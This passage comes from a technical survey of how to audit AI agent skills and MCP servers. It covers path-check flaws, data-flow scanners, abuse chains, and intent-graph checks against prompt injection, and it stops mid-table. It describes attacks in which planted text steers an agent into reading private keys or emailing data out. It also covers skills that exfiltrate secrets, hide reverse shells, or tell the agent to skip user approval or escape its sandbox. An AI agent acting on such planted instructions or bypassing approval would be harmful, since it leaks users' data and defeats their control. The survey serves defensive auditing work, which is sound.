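The size of the effect is less certain. The experiment used one small model and one benchmark. When the same model judged the raw skills with no surrounding system, its recall was 0.640, well above 0.292, so some of the fall probably comes from removing a component that the rest of the system relied on. For a model that tends to flag too much, purpose might mostly remove false alarms instead.

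The extra false alarms would also be a bigger problem on a real registry. If malicious skills were as rare as Liu and colleagues found, the intent analysis would add about 45 false alarms for each extra attack it caught.

### When the author writes the description

The necessity test starts from a description written by the tool's author, who may have left something out through carelessness or to hide it. Two large studies have measured how often descriptions and behaviour differ, with very different results.

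Wu, Li and Liu's method, Behavioral Integrity Verification, sorts what a skill can do into 29 types of capability, such as reading a credential or making an outbound web request. Code-analysis programs and a language model identify the capabilities that the skill's metadata declares and those that appear in its code and instructions, and the method then lists the differences. Capabilities that are present but undeclared are the dangerous ones, while those that are declared but never used are usually harmless and often left over from a template.

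The method found 250,706 mismatches among 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one. In the human review by He and colleagues, only 9.4% of skills had a mismatch.

Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. The 80.0% figure includes declared capabilities that the skill never uses, and is based on treating the instructions in SKILL.md as behaviour, not disclosure. A skill that explains its use of an API key in those instructions, but not in its metadata, could therefore count as a mismatch, whereas He and colleagues would count the key as disclosed. They set aside a further 24.3% of skills whose descriptions were merely less detailed than the code. The samples differ too, because He and colleagues studied only skills with code and took them from other sources.

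Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a plain-language account of Behavioral Integrity Verification, attributes the vast majority of mismatches to sloppy documentation. This claim rests on a classifier that labelled 81.1% of 163,754 mismatches as developer oversight and 18.9% as hostile intent. Documentation error in the narrow sense accounts for 38.2%. The rest of the 81.1% includes helper code, unused declarations, and 8,004 cases that the classifier could not identify as either oversight or hostile intent.

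This split is a poor guide to the chance that an undeclared capability is hostile, because it also counts unused declarations, which can hardly be attacks. About 99,000 of the classified mismatches are undeclared capabilities. If nearly all of the roughly 31,000 hostile labels belong to these, about 31% of them are labelled hostile.

But the hostile labels are doubtful, because nobody checked them against human judgement. Fixed rules assigned nearly half of the labels, and one rule labels a skill "credential theft" if it accesses credentials without declaring it and also sends outbound network traffic. ClawCall, the phone-call skill that sends its key to the service that issued it, would match that rule if its metadata didn't mention the key. Wu, Li and Liu acknowledge that their analysis does not record where data goes, so it can't distinguish a skill's own service from any other server.

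The classifier also put 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent through its instructions in a hostile category. The first rule assigns every such mismatch to a hostile category, so the figure mostly reflects that rule and is not a strong signal.

The classifier called 4,397 of the 49,943 skills malicious, or 8.8%. ClawHub's own review put the share at about 0.3% at the end of May 2026. The registry had presumably removed many known attacks by then, and its review may have missed others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the classifier overcounts.

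He and colleagues avoid the problem by making no claim about intent. In 212 of the 413 mismatches their checker correctly found, the skill used an undeclared credential and sent it to an outside service. An author who forgot to declare the credential and one who meant to steal it would both produce that pattern. The auditor should therefore keep such a finding open until they know whose credential it was and who received it.

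The opposite problem occurs when an attacker writes a description that matches the malicious code. If a weather tool's description includes the line "backs up your agent's settings to our cloud", and the tool does that, there is no mismatch to find. Unit 42 concedes that its method is not robust against an attacker who writes descriptions to confuse the language model, and He and colleagues assume that authors are not trying to deceive anyone. On malicious skills collected from real registries, most of *SKILLLITE*'s remaining errors were attacks that looked consistent with the declared function.

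The best protection is to work out what the tool needs from the job people install it to do, not from its author's list. The weather tool's backup fails that test even if the author discloses it openly. It also helps to compare the tool with others that do the same job. Wu, Li and Liu cite earlier research on mobile apps that compared each app's behaviour with what was normal for its advertised category. If ten weather tools work with only a location and a weather key, there should be a good reason for an eleventh to require more.

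The same test applies to the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that these descriptions disclose auxiliary functions, data flows to outside parties, and any changes the tool makes. If the server runs on the user's computer, an auditor can compare the description with the code. If another organisation runs it, the auditor often cannot see the code and may only be able to judge whether the task needs the data the agent sends.

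### What the surrounding project adds

Many skills sit inside a larger code repository, which the auditor can compare with the skill's own description. A skill's request for a database password makes more sense if the project around it is a database tool. Holzbauer and colleagues used this idea when they rechecked their 2,887 flagged cases.

Each case received a repository-context score. A language model's judgement of how well the skill fitted the project made up 70% of the score. The model read extracts from the skill, the project's README file and up to three other files. The other 30% came from facts about the repository, such as its age, activity and popularity. Of the 2,887 cases, 48.3% scored 60 or more, 47.6% scored between 40 and 60, and 121 cases (4.2%) scored below 40.

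About 72% of the skills matched their project's general topic at least moderately, but only 38.5% resembled its code to that degree. A matching topic makes an operation more plausible, but does not show that the task needs the operation.

Holzbauer and colleagues counted 15 cases as still suspicious because the skill matched its repository, the repository itself looked suspicious, and it was not a security tool. That count doesn't measure whether a tool's purpose needs the access. It also leaves out any skill unrelated to the project around it, which is the very pattern an auditor should worry about. The 121 low-scoring cases are probably a better place to start for the necessity test.

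As a check, two researchers inspected a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. The result is encouraging, but a sample this small is still compatible with up to about 15% of the flagged repositories being bad. The researchers also judged each repository as a whole, so they could have missed a single harmful skill in one that otherwise looked fine.

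How much a repository adds to the evidence about a skill's purpose depends on who controls it. If the skill's author also wrote everything else in the repository, the README is just a longer description by the same person. Among the repositories with flagged skills, 43.4% had no stars (GitHub users' marks of approval) and 66.5% had no forks (copies made for further work), so there is often little sign that anyone else has looked at the code.

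Support is more independent when someone other than the skill's author had to accept the skill. The strongest support is the skill's presence in the official repository of the service whose key it reads, since that service already has the key. A project with several maintainers who review each other's changes also offers some support, as does code that people were using for the same purpose long before the skill appeared. A few years of other people's contributions are much harder to fake than a convincing README, which an attacker can write in an afternoon.

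Popularity and age are weaker evidence. Repositories with flagged skills did not stand out on such measures from a random comparison set of 1,500.

A project's owner can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could have claimed. Marketplaces were still sending users to them for 121 skills (by coincidence the same number as above), and one had 159 stars. A new owner could have replaced the skills without any change to the marketplace links, so the auditor needs to check that the people who built a project's reputation still control it.

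## Deciding whether the access stays within bounds

A tool can have more access than it needs, even when it needs that kind of access. A tool that edits a software project has to read and write files, but it doesn't need the owner's tax returns. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that can read and write the whole home directory when it needs only one project folder. It also describes how access builds up over time as developers request more permissions for new features and nobody withdraws them when those features are removed.

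An operation that passes the necessity test therefore needs a second check, on how far the access extends.

### A checklist of bounds

| Bound | Test |
|---|---|
| Which files or accounts | Put a dummy secret just outside what the task needs and ask the tool for it. The tool should refuse. |
| Reading or writing | Run the tool with read-only permission. If the task still works, the tool did not need to write. |
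| Where data goes | List every server that receives data, who runs it, and what each request contains. Each recipient should need what it gets. |
| How long access lasts | Finish the task, then look for programs still running, logins still open and keys still stored. |
| What the user was told and approved | Read the approval message alone and predict the files, recipients and changes. Then compare the prediction with a recorded run. |
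| Whether the effect can be undone | Run the action on test data and try to restore the earlier state. If that fails, the tool should ask first. |

Most of these tests involve running the tool, because a list of capabilities doesn't show their limits. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that makes such lists. The scanner found at least one capability in each of 491 samples from a benchmark of poisoned tools. It would presumably also list file writing for a harmless file editor, so this result is weak evidence that it can tell bounded from unbounded access.

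Developers of MCP servers can label their tools as read-only, destructive, or open to the outside world. The protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives cautious defaults for unlabelled tools, which are assumed to be not read-only, possibly destructive, and in contact with outside systems. The labels are only hints, and the program that connects to a server must not rely on them unless the server is trusted. An auditor can test a "read-only" label. If the tool writes a file, the user has approved its use based on false information.

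Whether a data transfer stays within bounds depends on both who receives the data and what it contains. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that an approved destination can still receive data it should not. A translation service may need the paragraph the user wants translated, but not the rest of the folder.

The bounds also affect one another. Permanently deleting files is acceptable if the user saw the list and agreed to it, but much less acceptable if the tool chose the files itself. Disclosure is harder to repair than most changes to a disk because, although the owner of a leaked key can replace it, nobody can make a medical record private again after a stranger has read it.

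### A tool that takes a path

Suppose an MCP server offers a tool called read_note, which returns a note from the folder /home/ana/notes. The agent supplies a path, and the server returns the text of the file at that path. Reading files is necessary for this tool, so the finding "reads local files" passes the first check.

The server runs as a process on Ana's computer with Ana's permissions, so it can open her notes, but also her browser data and the private keys she uses to log in to other machines. If the code opens whatever path it receives, the folder named in the description does not restrict which of these files the server can open.

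The agent chooses the path that the note reader opens, and it also reads emails and web pages that other people wrote. Text in one of those can steer the agent into asking for a file that Ana would not ask for herself, such as her private key. This attack is called prompt injection.

The usual repair is to check that the path lies inside the notes folder, but developers often get this check wrong. If the check only compares the beginnings of the two paths, it will accept /home/ana/notes-private, because that path also starts with /home/ana/notes. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can also sit inside the folder and lead out of it. The reference Filesystem server for MCP has had both flaws. The code has to find the file's real location before checking it, and the auditor should test the check with a dummy secret rather than assume it works.

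The other bounds are easier to check here. The tool only reads, so there is nothing on the disk to restore. It returns the text to the agent, so the agent and any company that runs the model are also recipients. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) notes that many agents put a tool's output straight into the model's next prompt, where it can influence later actions. The server process usually runs for the whole session, although it needs each file for only a moment.

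Approval is the weakest of Ana's protections. She may see a message that names the tool and the path, and she can refuse. Her approval starts the call but does not limit which files the server process can open.

### Inferring a boundary and testing it

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, automated this kind of check for MCP servers. They compare two sets for each tool. Reach is every file that the tool can be made to read or write by someone who influences its arguments. B is every file that the tool's description and set-up justify it in reading or writing. The tool exceeds its bounds when

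Reach ⊄ B,

which means that at least one reachable file lies outside the justified set.

B, the set of permitted locations, is the hard part to determine because hardly any server specifies it. Huang and colleagues infer it from the server's launch settings, the arguments that hold paths, the tool's description, and the paths in the source code. A language model drafts a list from the first three. The system then adds what the code needs to run, such as its libraries, and divides the list into locations the tool may change and those it may only read.

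Evidence for B varies in strength. A folder named in the launch settings is strong evidence of the intended limit, and so is a path check that the developer tried to write. A default storage folder in the code is weaker evidence, and a tool's name is weaker still. A name like "read_build_log" suggests a limit but doesn't specify which logs or which folder.

The system then plants a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests:

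1. It asks for the credential with no sandbox. The test succeeds if the credential's contents come back, which shows that the tool can disclose the file.
2. It asks for the harmless file inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary. The request must work, which shows that the limits leave room for ordinary use.
3. It repeats the first request inside the sandbox. The credential must not come back.

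One tool that failed was git_add, in Anthropic's Git MCP server. It stages files, meaning it marks them for the next saved version of a project, and it accepted files from outside the project folder. Staging a file returned none of its contents, but a second tool, which shows staged changes, then displayed them. In the sandbox, staging and displaying a project file worked as usual, while trying the same with the planted credential produced a permission error. The developers have since fixed the flaw by staging files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects files from outside the project.

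Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and could classify 4,806 of them. Of these, 787 (16.4%) handled files even though that was not their main purpose. This justifies only a closer look, since a server that remembers a user's preferences has to save them somewhere. A source code scan flagged 10,304 possible flaws in 2,818 of the 4,292 servers it could analyse.

The three tests confirmed 150 cases. Each case is one tool tested against one inferred boundary, so a single server can account for several. In 136 cases the tool returned the planted credential, and the other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as changed files. Only 38 cases involved bypassing a path check in the code, so in most cases there was probably no check to bypass. The researchers reported 13 findings to developers, including two in the Git server that received CVE numbers, the public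 identifiers for known vulnerabilities.

The count of 150 cannot be generalised to all MCP servers, because the tests covered only open-source servers that ran on a local machine and passed several filters. Nearly all of these were written for Node.js or in Python.

Two of the automated classifiers made few errors when tested against hand-labelled examples. The classifier that checks whether a tool can reach beyond its described operation had 1 false alarm and 6 misses on 300 tools. The one that detects faulty path checks had 7 false alarms and 1 miss on 297 findings.

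The inferred boundaries are less certain, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their accuracy. The planted credential always lies outside the boundary and the sandbox enforces that boundary, so the third test mostly shows that the sandbox works. The second test would expose a boundary that is far too narrow, but only if the one harmless request happened to need the missing access. If the language model set too narrow a boundary for a file manager that is meant to open any file, the tool would still fail. An auditor who uses this method should have a person confirm each boundary before treating a failure as a flaw.

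### A missing limit or deliberate collection

A tool that returns Ana's private key on request is dangerous, but nothing so far suggests that its author wants the key. Huang and colleagues assume throughout that tool authors are honest and that the attacker is an outsider who influences what the agent asks for. Their 150 cases are therefore vulnerabilities, and it would be a mistake to call the servers malicious.

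The most useful evidence is usually who chooses the file and who receives it. When a tool only lacks a limit, the caller supplies the path, the code treats every path alike, and the contents go back to the caller. When the collection is deliberate, the author has normally chosen the file, the recipient or both. In rankaj, the fake weather tool, the author chose both the settings file and the address that received it, so no outsider had to trick the skill into sending it.

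A hostile author could leave out a path check on purpose and exploit the gap later, and the code would look exactly like an honest mistake. Because the auditor can't determine intent from the code alone, they should record a vulnerability and note any other evidence of intent. Either way, anyone deciding whether to install the tool should wait for a fix or run it in a sandbox that enforces the missing limit.

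### Following a value through the code

A tool can accept a path and open files without the path determining which file it opens. Data-flow analysis checks for this connection by following a value from where the program receives or reads it (the source) to where the program uses it (the sink). If the code makes the value safe along the way, for example by checking that a path stays in the right folder, the analysis treats the flow as harmless.

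*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to MCP servers. The sources are the arguments that an agent passes to a tool, and the sinks are 93 JavaScript and TypeScript functions and 274 Python functions that run commands, send web requests or handle files. The analysis maps how values pass between the server's functions and raises an alert when an argument can reach a sink without passing an adequate check. A second pass identifies which of the server's tools contains the flow.

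An alert at this stage is a prediction, so VIPER-MCP tries to confirm it. A language model writes requests to an agent connected to the server, while monitoring code records whether the suspect value reaches the sink. If the value does not reach it, the system revises the request and tries again. This process confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 39,884 public repositories.

Sun and colleagues then compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts had found free of this type of flaw. MCPSafetyScanner uses several language-model agents to probe a running server. Cisco's MCP scanner, which also did poorly in the test by King and colleagues, evaluates tools based on their descriptions and settings.

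| Scanner | Sound servers flagged (of 130) | Vulnerable servers missed (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |

Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms from both rival scanners to a similar mistake. MCPSafetyScanner often treated ordinary capabilities, such as access to files or processes, as signs of compromise. Cisco's scanner used a language model that assessed a tool's stated purpose rather than how its code worked, so it labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe. Any honest description of a tool for managing a company's servers will sound dangerous, even if the tool is legitimate.

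A tool's description may also give no sign of a real flaw in its code. For example, the bytebot server has a tool for writing files. Its code inserted the file path, unchecked, into a command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could craft a path that ran other commands.

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP in two ways. First, VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Its 10 misses involved types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they were presumably all among the other 63, where its miss rate would be about 16%. That is still far below the other scanners' overall miss rates. Second, the other two scanners were built to look for a broader range of problems than the one in this test. Zero false alarms out of 130 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and a low rate is to be expected from a system that reports only flaws it has managed to trigger.

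A clean result from VIPER-MCP can't show that a server is benign, because VIPER-MCP detects vulnerabilities, not intent. Its analysis starts from values that the agent supplies. A weather tool that reads a fixed settings file and sends the contents to the tool's author uses no such value, so it would raise no alert. Sun and colleagues also exclude tools whose advertised purpose is to do something powerful, such as running any command the user types.

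An auditor can apply the same technique more generally, treating the place where a tool reads a secret as the source and the tool's outgoing requests as the sinks, to see which secrets go to which servers. *MCP-SandboxScan* does something similar at run time by comparing a tool's output with the files and environment variables it could read. The two methods complement each other, because a text comparison can miss a value that the tool has changed, and code analysis can miss flows through parts it doesn't model.

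### Abuse chains

Reading an API key and sending a web request are both ordinary operations, but sending the key to an unrelated server is not. An abuse chain is a sequence of operations that is harmful as a whole, though each step may look ordinary. An auditor who assesses findings one at a time can therefore approve every step of a chain that steals a key.

*SKILLLITE* therefore has its model consider combinations of operations as well as single ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding code from the findings, leaving the model with a bare list of operations, recall fell from 0.961 to 0.612 and the false-positive rate rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.062.

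Two suspicious operations in one tool form a chain only if something connects them, usually the same piece of data, so the auditor should confirm that the secret itself leaves the machine. Even a connected sequence may be innocent, as in ClawCall, where it is just a login. The sequence would be a leak if ClawCall's key went to an advertising company, even though each operation would look the same in a list of findings.

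Some chains involve no secret. A tool might download a file, make it executable and set it to run at every start-up. An installer does this for a program the user chose. The same steps would be alarming in a currency converter, because its task needs nothing to persist after the conversion. The downloaded file connects the steps in this chain, and the bound to check is how long its effects last.

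A chain can also span more than one tool. Neither step in the Git example disclosed anything on its own, because staging returned no contents and the display tool showed only what was already staged. Huang and colleagues warn of a harder case, in which one tool writes a file that a second tool later reads, and each stays within its own boundary. Their tests cover only sequences specified in advance. *MCP-38* makes the wider point that an attacker who controls an agent has the combined capabilities of every tool loaded at that moment. An audit of a single server can't rule out such combinations, but it can record what the server would contribute to one, such as access to private files or a way to send data out.

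The user's request matters for chains too. Posting a summary of someone's email in a chat channel is a leak if a stranger's message prompted it, even though the same code runs when the user asks for it.

### Checking single actions against the user's request

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) applies the same reasoning to each action an agent takes. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write a plan called an intent graph. It lists the steps the task needs, the tools allowed for each step, any argument values the request fixes (such as a named recipient), and any required order of steps. Because the model writes the plan first, instructions hidden in a web page or a message cannot add to it.

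Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan. It blocks a call if the tool is not listed or is called too early, and flags a call if its arguments don't fit the plan.

In one test task, the user asked for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan allowed only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contained a planted instruction to email an outside address, and the agent tried to follow it. Sending email was not in the plan, so the check blocked that call and let the two lookups through.

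Shavit tested the method on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, using recordings of an agent built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The recordings cover 97 tasks without an attack and 629 attacked runs. The attack compromised the agent in 300 of the attacked runs. The results below come from the 76 tasks Shavit set aside for testing. An attack counts as stopped if the check flags its first harmful call. The flagged tasks include the blocked ones.

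| Checks applied | Attacks that still succeed | Benign tasks flagged | Benign tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Allowed tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| The same, with local reads let through | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Allowed tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| The same, with local reads let through | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

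The list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order of steps stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of benign tasks that the check blocks. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this design, because in about 15% of the benign tasks the agent used a tool that was not in the plan.

The most useful refinement is to let calls that only read the user's own data skip the check. Shavit sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read such data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 cut the share of benign tasks blocked from 16.2% to 8.8% when the check covered tools and arguments. No additional attack reached its harmful step, because a planted instruction to search the user's mail, for example, does no damage until a later call sends the results out or acts on them, and the check still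 covers those calls.

Fetching a web page is also a read, but the request can carry data in its address. When Shavit let these fetches skip the full set of checks too, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. An auditor should therefore confirm that no data leaves the machine during a read before clearing it as harmless.

The finding that letting local reads through doesn't weaken security depends on how stopped attacks are counted. If an attack counts as stopped only when the check flags its first malicious call, allowing these reads raises the attack success rate under the full set of checks from 3.3% to 11.4%, because many attacks begin with a lookup. Shavit introduced the measure based on the harmful step after seeing this result. That measure seems better because it tracks the damage, but it would miss an attack that does its harm through reading alone.

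False alarms are still a serious problem. A user who gave the agent 20 ordinary tasks a day would see about five flagged, and nearly two of those blocked, under the combined setting with the fewest false alarms. Shavit had a second model review the flagged calls without showing it any tool output that might contain planted instructions. In that setting, it cleared 7 of 28 benign calls and none of 226 harmful ones, and the share of benign tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. These percentages come from one set of plans, so the starting figure differs slightly from the table.

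These results come from an old agent that was fairly easy to trick. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so the check had nothing to prevent. Replaying recordings also assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but a real one might find another way to cause the same harm or finish the user's task. A simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed in full runs without reducing the number of tasks completed. This evidence seems to strongly support limiting an agent to the tools its task needs, but gives only modest support for the more elaborate checks.

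The check is also limited to the agent's calls. Shavit trusts the list of tools and does not examine what a server does after it receives a call. If the user asks for a forecast, a call to the weather tool fits the plan, so the check will allow it even if the tool also sends the user's settings file to the tool's author. Detecting that transfer requires an audit of the tool itself.

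## Gathering and weighing counterevidence

Suppose a skill transcribes recorded meetings, and an audit finds that it uploads files to an address its description does not mention. The upload could be innocent, because many transcription tools process recordings on a server. The auditor must be able to check any counterevidence that supports this explanation without taking the word of the skill's author.

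An item of counterevidence should lower suspicion only as far as benign tools are more likely to have it than malicious ones:

odds of malice afterwards = odds before × (share of malicious tools with the item ÷ share of benign tools with it).

Suppose 90% of benign skills and 80% of malicious ones promised to respect the user's privacy. Finding the promise would multiply the odds of malice by 0.89, a change hardly worth recording. If half of benign skills but only 1% of malicious ones appeared in the official repository of the service they connect to, finding a skill there would divide the odds of malice by 50. Attackers copy whatever is easy to copy, so an item that is harder to fake is usually stronger evidence that a skill is benign.

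A claim that the same author repeats in the description, the README and the code comments counts as one piece of evidence, not three.

### Ranking counterevidence by how hard it is to fake

The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest, with the transcription skill as the example.

| Kind | Example | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Author's assurance | The README promises that recordings stay private. | One sentence |
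| Documentation | The setup guide names the transcription company and lists what the skill sends. | A detailed text that also agrees with the code |
| Code that enforces a limit | The upload function rejects every address except the company's. | A check that looks sound but has a way around it |
| Independent provenance | The transcription company publishes the skill in its own repository. | Control of the company's account |
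| Observed behaviour | A network log shows one upload, to the company, holding only the recording. | A skill that behaves differently when somebody is testing it |

Documentation is better evidence than a bare assurance because the auditor can check its specific claims against the code. The review by He and colleagues suggests that documentation is usually accurate, but most of the skills they studied presumably had honest authors, so the finding is weak evidence about documentation written to deceive. Some attacks work through the documentation itself. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 (86.3%) put a harmless-looking task behind a fake prerequisite that the user or the agent had to install. The auditor can't clear such a skill on the basis of a setup guide that explains why the download is necessary.

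Independent provenance is evidence about who published a tool, and therefore about intent. It is much weaker evidence that the tool was built carefully, because a reputable company can easily publish a skill that uploads too much.

Evidence that is hard to fake can still cover very little. A network log covers only the run that produced it, whereas a correct address check in the code applies to every run. An auditor can use both, reading the code to see what the skill should always do and using the log to confirm that reading.

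### Matching the evidence to the suspicion

The transcription skill does need network access, but that does not explain an upload to an undisclosed address, because the skill would need network access even if the address belonged to a thief.

An attacker can give generic reasons of this kind for almost any attack. *MalSkillBench* points out that a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on the user's task, so its author can present each hostile step as part of that task. Reading credentials can be described as setting up authentication, collecting files as synchronising context, and running commands as starting a helper program. Honest skills also do these things, so the explanation has to cover the particular credential, file or command.

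| Finding | Too general | Specific enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a file to an undisclosed address | The tool needs network access. | The address belongs to the service the user signed up for, and the request holds only the file the user chose. |
| Decodes hidden text and runs it | The tool handles compressed files. | The auditor has decoded the text, and it only does something the task needs. |
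| Downloads and runs an installer | The tool has dependencies. | The file comes from the named vendor and matches the fingerprint that the vendor publishes. |
| Reads an access token | The tool has to log in. | The tool reads one token and sends it only to the service that issued it. |

Specific counterevidence may refute only part of a finding. If the transcription skill's address does belong to the right company, that removes the suspicion of theft, but the author should still have named the company in the description.

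Two language models judged the presentation-editing skill safe despite its hidden reverse shell, which clearly shows how a generic explanation can go wrong. The shell came from one line in a 38 KB file, and Wu, Li and Liu report that the decoded line tried to connect to a fixed address every 30 seconds. Even if the skill needed every capability that one of the models called necessary, that would not explain the connection.

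The finding must also be specific, or there is nothing definite to explain. He and colleagues built their checker to record the exact operation in the source code, including details such as the name of the key and the destination of the request, because a broad label like "reads a file" covers reading both a private key and a harmless data file.

### Reassurance needs more checking than alarm

An auditor who doubts a warning will usually investigate it. Language models seem to do the same, but they also seem to accept reassurance much more readily than warnings. Liu and Gao (2026) found this in *Trusting the Tool* when they tested models on C and C++ code.

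The study used pairs of functions, one with a vulnerability and one with the fix. Models received the same function with different notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were true, and others were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

Some models caught far fewer real flaws when given a false assurance that a missing check was present than when given a true note about the same code. The largest drop was 19 percentage points. False alarms about missing checks never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In a follow-up with seven more models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 points more than false alarms did. True notes raised accuracy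 by only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably fix this. The instruction that worked best at first was to treat assurances as claims to verify, but its benefit disappeared on new data. Checking the notes first worked better. A model compared each note with the code in a separate call, and the auditing model was then shown which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

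These experiments tested accidental flaws in single functions, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for malicious skills. But every item of counterevidence is an assurance, so the same weakness probably applies here too. An auditor who uses a language model should have it verify each item separately before it judges the whole tool. The model should do this without knowing who wrote the code or what an earlier audit concluded, because Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that both can change a model's verdict on identical code.

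### How SKILLLITE reaches a verdict

*SKILLLITE*, the system that infers a skill's purpose before it looks at sensitive operations, builds counterevidence into its final judgment. A small language model receives a report in which each entry gives the behaviour, the file, the matching text, the surrounding lines and the strength of the evidence. The model then works through four steps:

1. **Necessity.** It decides whether the skill's declared function requires each behaviour.
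2. **Benign counterevidence.** It looks for direct evidence of an innocent explanation.
3. **Abuse chain.** It decides whether the behaviours form a harmful sequence.
4. **Verdict.** It calls the skill malicious or not, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and its reasons.

Under the prompt's default rules, a sensitive capability alone is not enough for a malicious verdict, and the model should normally treat necessary and proportionate behaviour as benign. Strong behaviour that is unexplained or deceptive supports a malicious verdict.

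Suppose the report on the transcription skill lists three behaviours: uploading the recording, sending an API key, and searching the user's documents folder. The upload and the key pass the necessity step if a server does the transcription. The address they go to is undisclosed, which is still suspicious, but the code shows that it belongs to the company that issued the key. None of this explains the search. If the skill adds the documents to the upload, the three behaviours form a chain, and a malicious verdict is reasonable. If it only collects names from the documents to improve its spelling, and keeps them on the computer, the skill is more likely over-privileged.

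In the example, an auditor who crosses the upload off the list after step 2 may not notice in step 3 that the documents leave the machine through it. Auditors should therefore keep behaviours with an innocent explanation on the list until they have looked for chains.

*SKILLLITE* reads only the skill's package and does not run it, so the model can find documentation and limits in the code, but not the strongest kinds of counterevidence, such as a network log or the service's own repository. This may partly explain why it passes some attacks whose behaviour seems to fit their stated function. It missed about 41 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and flagged 4.8% of 299 benign skills. Some of the 41 may not be real misses, because Yang and colleagues later disputed many of the 157 labels.

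### A stricter rule for risks to the user's control

For what *SKILLLITE* calls "critical agentic risks", the model must find direct counterevidence that addresses the specific risk, not just a general functional reason. The published prompt does not list these risks, but the system's detectors for agent control look for skills that bypass user approval, escape the sandbox, take over the agent's sequence of actions or act without confirmation.

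There are good reasons to treat removing approval or sandboxing differently from reading a file or a key. Approval and sandboxing limit the damage when an auditor has misjudged something else, so a skill that removes them makes every other mistake more harmful. Skills also rarely need to remove them, because most tasks still work if the agent asks first. The usual justification, that skipping approval saves time, is true of both honest and malicious skills, so it doesn't help an auditor tell them apart.

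A backup skill might tell the agent not to ask for confirmation, and its author might explain that backups run at night, when nobody is there to answer. This is a plausible reason for unattended backups, but the instruction would also cover deleting files or sending them to a stranger. Counterevidence specific to this risk would show that the user switched on unattended mode, that the code limits it to copying files into a folder the user chose, and that the agent still asks before taking any other action.

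The burden falls on legitimate automation tools whose developers wrote a broad instruction for convenience. This seems acceptable, since narrowing the instruction is usually easy and makes the tool safer.

How much the rule improves results is unknown, because *SKILLLITE* did not compare the final judgment with and without it. Its ablation tests removed other parts of the system one at a time: evidence extraction, intent analysis and the step that adds surrounding code to the findings. The results by type of attack are only weak evidence of the rule's effect. On the MalSkillBench data, *SKILLLITE* detected 99.3% of reverse shells, and its errors were concentrated in a few categories, including attacks that change the agent's role or goal. These misses don't show that the rule is useless, because a strict rule can't help when the detectors fail to notice the behaviour. Running the same model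 with and without this one-line rule would be an easy way to measure its effect.

Wu, Li and Liu enforce a similar idea outside the model. Their system calls a skill malicious if the language model says so or if fixed rules rate the structural evidence as high risk:

malicious = model says malicious OR structural risk is high or critical.

The risk is critical if, for example, the code downloads a file and then runs it, or encodes data and then sends it. If the evidence comes only from the written instructions and includes fewer than two indicators, the rating can't exceed medium. This override applied to the presentation skill.

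On 906 skills, the full system had a recall of 92.8% and flagged 2.2% of benign skills. When the same language model read the skills in a single pass, it had a recall of 69% and flagged 0.6% of benign skills. Wu, Li and Liu did not measure the override separately from the structured evidence the model also received, so the override's contribution is unclear.

An override of this sort prevents a persuasive explanation from clearing a dangerous finding, but it also blocks a correct one. Its rules ignore who receives the data, so if a skill encodes a file and sends it to the user's own storage account, proof of who owns the account would not change the verdict. *SKILLLITE*'s rule allows for such proof but relies on the model to apply the rule properly.

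### Scoring evidence by its quality

In Truong-Le and colleagues' system, an agent tries out the skill in a sandbox while other programs record system calls, network traffic and changes to files. The detector looks for harmful patterns in these records, such as a download followed by execution. Each pattern has a base score of 40, 70 or 100 for low, medium or high severity, which the detector multiplies by a weight that depends on the quality of the evidence.

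| Evidence | Weight | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of security risks that nobody can trace to a concrete source | 0.45 | At most 25 |
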